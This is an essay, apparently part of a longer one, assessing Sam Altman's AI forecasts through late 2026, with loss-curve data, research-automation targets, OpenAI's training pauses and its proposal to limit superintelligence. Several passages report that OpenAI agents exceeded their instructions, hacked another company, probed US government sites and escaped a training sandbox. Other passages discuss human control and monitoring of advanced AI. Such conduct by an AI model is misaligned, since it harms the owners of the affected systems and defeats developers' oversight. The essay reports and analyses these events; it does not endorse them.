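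Matt Yglesias asked which new policies Altman thought a richer world could consider. On this point Mowshowitz defended Altman, arguing that naming painful trade-offs before anyone has to make them invites attack and achieves little, and that a richer society could work out the details later if it still controlled its future.

The 2023 plan had included more caution. OpenAI wrote then that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI, that it should submit to independent audits before releases, and that the most advanced projects might need to limit the growth of their training compute. Altman mentioned none of this in June 2025. "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company," he wrote, five months after saying that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI. (He came back to limits in late 2026.)

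### Has progress sped up?

In November 2026, OpenAI published some of the best evidence on the shape of the curve. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), released the company's record of pretraining loss and argued that most techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in a text, then averaging the results.

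The test text came from OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model reached about 0.76. Those scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50 percent.

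METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then measured how fast the loss was falling. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) worked with Tom Cunningham to fit two straight lines to the results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

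If compute grows at a constant rate, a scaling law by itself predicts that the removable error falls by the same fraction each year, so the yearly drop gets smaller. For the drop to get larger, compute must have grown faster or training methods must have improved.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain, though. Depending on how METR fits the trend, the speed-up is anywhere from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The test set is also small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. But he notes that the loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the ratio is large partly because the earlier period was slow.

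That slow period may explain the jump. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with compute to spare. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If gw is right, the jump comes mostly from this backlog, and the loss should soon fall more slowly. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, and the two companies test on different data.

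Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), writing from Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Epoch's index, a gain of that size takes about a year and a half at the recent pace. Neither that index nor METR's own showed a break in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so reasoning and prediction can improve at different times.

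Other measures did speed up, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, and that a straight trend followed by a steeper one fitted those three best. The fourth, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. According to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*, the length of task that AI can complete went from doubling about every seven months to about every three and a half. The growth rate has therefore changed at least once, which doesn't fit Altman's single exponential, but a runaway curve would need the rate to keep rising.

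The most direct evidence on the research loop comes from Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on the company's internal capability index had become 1.9 times faster since October 2025, and thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, though it had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the reasoning.

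The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, doubts that the loop of AI speeding up its own development explains the recent acceleration. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's speed-up came in late 2025 and looks much the same. If AI were compounding its own progress, the frontier should have sped up twice and be moving four times as fast as before, but each company sped up only once. On this account, both companies learned to train reasoning models at scale, Anthropic later than OpenAI, and Altman's "takeoff" would be a one-time increase in speed.

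Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, cautiously leans the other way. He splits the loop into three links: better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to increase total research effort even if compute for experiments is scarce, and that effort has to produce better AI. He found the first link much stronger than he had expected and the other two a little stronger. Scarce compute could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some algorithms also pay off only in very large training runs, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, judged that this would slow the loop only slightly. He thinks that whether the loop can accelerate on fixed compute, that is, whether e is above zero, "could still go either way".

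Takeoff didn't always feel fast, even inside OpenAI. When the company released GPT-5.5 in 2026, Pachocki called recent progress "surprisingly slow" and promised "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

### Insights, robots and work by December 2026

The forecast of novel insights in 2026 came true. OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics, and Techkoll reported that OpenAI said in December that one of its models had disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions. The conjecture was that any smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere must also match the standard sphere in the stricter sense needed for calculus. Mathematicians had tried for decades to settle it, so the result counts as a novel insight.

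Altman's "likely" may have sounded bolder in June 2025 than it was, because Pachocki had already told *Nature* there was evidence of models discovering new things (The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence*). But few people would have taken "novel insights" to mean a result of this size within 18 months.

The robot forecast runs to the end of 2027, and as worded it is almost certain to come true, because robot arms have been doing one real-world task, welding cars, since the 1960s. Altman presumably meant general-purpose robots that can take on unfamiliar jobs. A harder milestone, and the one to watch for his third loop, is robots doing a substantial share of the work of making robots, from mining to factory work.

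Altman set no date for the loss of whole classes of jobs, so employment figures for 2026 can't disprove his forecast. But he wrote that scientists were already saying AI had made them "two or three times more productive". The economist Robin Hanson asked why their wages hadn't then doubled or tripled. Mowshowitz put the question to OpenAI's model o3-pro. Its response was that contracts and pay scales adjust slowly, employers keep part of the gain, and wages depend more on the revenue a worker brings in than on technical output. The response included a rough estimate of a pay rise of perhaps 10 percent.

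That reply explains why wages are a poor test, but it doesn't make the scientists' own estimates reliable. People who enjoy a new tool can easily overestimate the time it saves. A scientist who writes code three times faster may also still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

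## What has Altman forecast since, and why does he now want limits?

In October 2025, four months after publishing "The Gentle Singularity", Altman gave dates for the research loop it describes. On a livestream, he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He said these goals were the main focus of OpenAI's research programme.

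### An intern and a researcher

OpenAI announced in early September 2026 that it had reached the first target, an intern-level research system. It said the system does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. There is no standard test for "intern-level", so OpenAI set the target, defined the term and judged whether it had succeeded.

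Figures from November roughly show what the claim means. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents could finish 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Agents that fail more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own can do several days' work only if somebody keeps checking them. Many interns also need checking, and OpenAI's definition includes human direction, so the target seems met in the modest sense that OpenAI gave it.

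OpenAI has varied the wording of its 2028 target. In *Built for broad benefit*, the company's June plan, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 "a significant fraction" of its research may come from AI systems working in tandem with its staff. Many intern-level systems could meet that target without any of them being a legitimate researcher. In September OpenAI returned to the stronger wording, reporting "strong progress" toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

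### Closer dates and a softer tone

Altman also brought forward his forecast for superintelligence. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. By the end of 2028, he added, more of the world's intellectual capacity might be inside data centres than outside them. The end of 2028 is 1,560 days after "The Intelligence Age", so this is the first of his forecasts that is clearly shorter than "a few thousand days". He still hedged it with "might" and "early versions".

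Two months later, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which gave no dates. It listed democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He argued that either a few companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, and that OpenAI should work for the second. The tone is softer than in the 2025 essay, and the piece doesn't mention event horizons or takeoff. But he expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments and rival developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". He could also imagine trading some of users' freedom for more resilience. He now allowed for a possible pause, though he didn't say when, and in the same piece he called OpenAI's old nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a 2019 model, "misplaced".

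The June plan had three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki expected that within a few years, AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress. They wanted an automated researcher partly for safety, arguing that alignment is a hard research problem and that human researchers will need AI to test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives.

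They did not address the problem that an AI that can speed up alignment research can also speed up every other kind of AI research, and that other research has more money behind it. Automated research makes the world safer only if alignment gains more from it than capability does, which depends on how OpenAI divides the work between them. They did call for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of frontier development "when needed". That brought back part of the 2023 plan, which Altman had left out of "The Gentle Singularity".

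By late July he was saying that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In August he told Time that he expected to have an internal system he would call AGI by 31 December 2026. Outsiders will have trouble checking this forecast because it depends on his own opinion of an unreleased system.

### Two pauses in three months

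In July OpenAI's technology, acting on its own, hacked another company. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI halted development of its models for the first time after disclosing the attack. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

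OpenAI's statements over the next few weeks were contradictory. Over one weekend in September, the company described how AI was accelerating its own research, while its chief scientist, Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). In an interview in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, rather than business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. He backed independent auditors and shared standards, but added that pacing AI does not mean stopping it (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

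On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again as AI develops. Condon connects the pause with the agents' behaviour on the government websites, but OpenAI later attributed it to an agent that had escaped from its training sandbox, the sealed environment where developers let a model practise. Both incidents could have contributed.

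President Trump did not support a general slowdown. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The limits proposal

On 18 November Altman told the New York Times that control of the future could pass to AI accidentally or deliberately. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that handing it over would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*. Twelve days later they published a proposal together, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their disagreement may be one reason the proposal gives few details.

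They proposed two principles. The first is that developers should accept limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold of capability. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They added that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control.

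Their main reason is new in Altman's writing. They argued that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Suppose an AI that shares people's goals proposes a plan for the world's energy supply that no human can follow. People would have to approve or reject it without understanding it. If such plans usually work, people will come to approve them all, and the AI will be making the decisions although nobody chose to let it.

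One objection is that people already depend on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, such as surgeons. But a patient can ask another surgeon, and no human could give a second opinion on a superintelligence. A harder objection comes from Altman's own 2025 definition of alignment, which rests on what people collectively want. If people want to stay in control, an AI that meets that definition would keep them in control, perhaps by declining to suggest plans they can't follow. A stronger version of the argument for limits is therefore that nobody could verify that a system so far beyond human understanding is aligned, so nobody should build one on the assumption that it is.

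Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to those that didn't, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The 2023 post was firmer on this and proposed an international inspectorate. Reports of Altman's later remarks differ on who would set the limits. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes limits imposed by governments, while *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an agreement among AI companies.

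### Can perplexity measure the gap?

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". The week before, Pachocki had urged rival companies to adopt it as a common benchmark (Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between. On OpenAI's test text, GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 gives a perplexity of 2.48, and the later model's 0.76 gives 2.14. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a perplexity of around 2.

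Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before they teach the model to use tools or act as an agent, and scaling laws let them estimate it before training starts. A limit on perplexity could therefore prevent a dangerous model from being created, whereas a test of a finished model's capabilities comes too late to do so.

But perplexity doesn't measure the distance between AI and people. Even old language models are far better than people at guessing the next token, so by this measure AI passed humans years ago, when it could barely hold a conversation. Someone would still have to decide what perplexity counts as "too far beyond us".

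A developer could also stay within the limit and keep making its models more capable through reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't capture. GPT-4o and o3, for example, have similar losses but very different abilities. Companies would also need a shared test text and have to keep it out of everyone's training data. OpenAI measured its published losses on its own code, which its rivals presumably can't use.

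### What changed after "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman still holds many of the views in his 2025 essay. He expects AI to become much smarter than people, make society far richer and bring discoveries that now sound like science fiction, and he fears that a few companies or people will control it. In August he told the podcaster David Senra that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026)). TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took this as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

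Altman no longer thinks it is enough to align superintelligence and then make it widely available. Under the 2026 proposal, even an aligned superintelligence may be so far ahead of people that it should not be built yet.

His view of the research loop changed too. In June 2025 he wrote with excitement about AI doing a decade of research in a month. On a podcast that the venture capital firm a16z released on 6 December 2026, he said he had "not super-high" confidence that developers could "push the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) without anything going wrong for people. He wanted limits on "how fast and how far" it goes. Sanders reports that he thought these limits mattered more than a rule that everyone should get to use a model before its developer uses it for automated research. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and found the conclusion hard to accept.

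This is in tension with OpenAI's targets. The company has made an automated AI researcher the core of its research programme, and a good enough automated researcher is most of what full recursive self-improvement requires. Altman would presumably answer that people will stay involved. The June plan describes a researcher that remains "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". But if AI does 95 percent of the research and people approve it, it isn't obvious whether that is a tandem or the button he is afraid to push, and he has not said where one becomes the other.

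### In the singularity, or on the eve of it?

Stanciuc reports that on the a16z podcast Altman also agreed with "the SF crowd", San Francisco's technologists, that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity". In July he had said the singularity was already here. Read literally, the two statements can't both be right, because he said it was still to come after saying it had arrived.

Someone who has crossed a black hole's event horizon has not yet reached the singularity at its centre, so Altman's June 2025 metaphor, "past the event horizon", is fairly consistent with his "on the eve" in December 2026. The July statement is harder to reconcile with either.

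All three statements can be true if the meaning of "singularity" has changed. In December Altman connected it with the AI he expects next. He said that, given a great deal of computing power and some way of learning from results, the coming models will "invent things that were just impossible to invent or discover before". His examples included new video games, chips, space elevators and nanobots. In that sense, the singularity is still ahead. But Altman may already be in one if the word means a period in which past experience stops being a guide, since he told his hosts that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029.

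Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so no evidence could settle the question. The research targets are much more useful than either statement for judging how fast AI is advancing.

His more concrete predictions on the podcast included the end of the common cold, although he conceded that experts disagree about how much AI can speed up biology while experiments are slow and data is limited. He also thought that GDP "may go down" as AI makes things cheaper, even while people live much better. GDP at current prices could fall for that reason, but GDP adjusted for inflation should rise unless statisticians underestimate how far prices have fallen.

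### Safety, competition or public relations?

OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. If one developer pauses alone, it loses customers and staff to its rivals, and somebody else builds the dangerous system a few months later, so the pause adds little safety. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had faced this problem itself, because the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

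Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, compared the news to a headline in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and sarcastically wished that someone could do something about it. Altman could indeed slow OpenAI down without anyone's permission, but the joke leaves out the argument about rivals. Umoh, in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, criticizes AI executives more broadly for describing a possible catastrophe while racing to make the technology more powerful.

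In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Whether he is right depends on whether people's capabilities include what they can do with AI. Altman said on the podcast that the limit need not last forever "because I think people will get smarter". Unaided people get smarter very slowly, if at all, so a limit tied to their abilities would hold AI back for decades. But people with AI assistants get more capable with every new model. If that counts, each advance in AI raises the limit on the next one, and the limit hardly restrains anything. The requirement to prove safeguards would still restrain developers, as long as someone other than the developer judged the proof.

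The proposal could also benefit the leading companies, which can afford teams to document safeguards, while a small challenger may not be able to. But a limit that stops the leaders lets the companies behind them catch up, which leaders would not normally want. Which effect is larger depends on where the limit is set, and Altman and Brockman did not specify that.

Competition probably influenced the timing. OpenAI's proposal appeared hours after Amodei published an essay calling for a speed limit on AI development. According to Landymore, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, well short of the 60 days he had previously called for. These commitments are small, but they are specific and Anthropic can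 keep them by itself, whereas OpenAI's more ambitious proposal takes effect only if others agree.

On the October 2025 livestream where he announced the research targets, Altman said a stock market listing was OpenAI's most likely path, given how much capital it would need. A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to appear responsible, and shared limits would keep it from being the only one to slow down. But it has little reason to tell future shareholders that it may stop training its main product again. That warning and the pause itself are better evidence than the proposal that Altman means what he says, because both went against OpenAI's financial interests.
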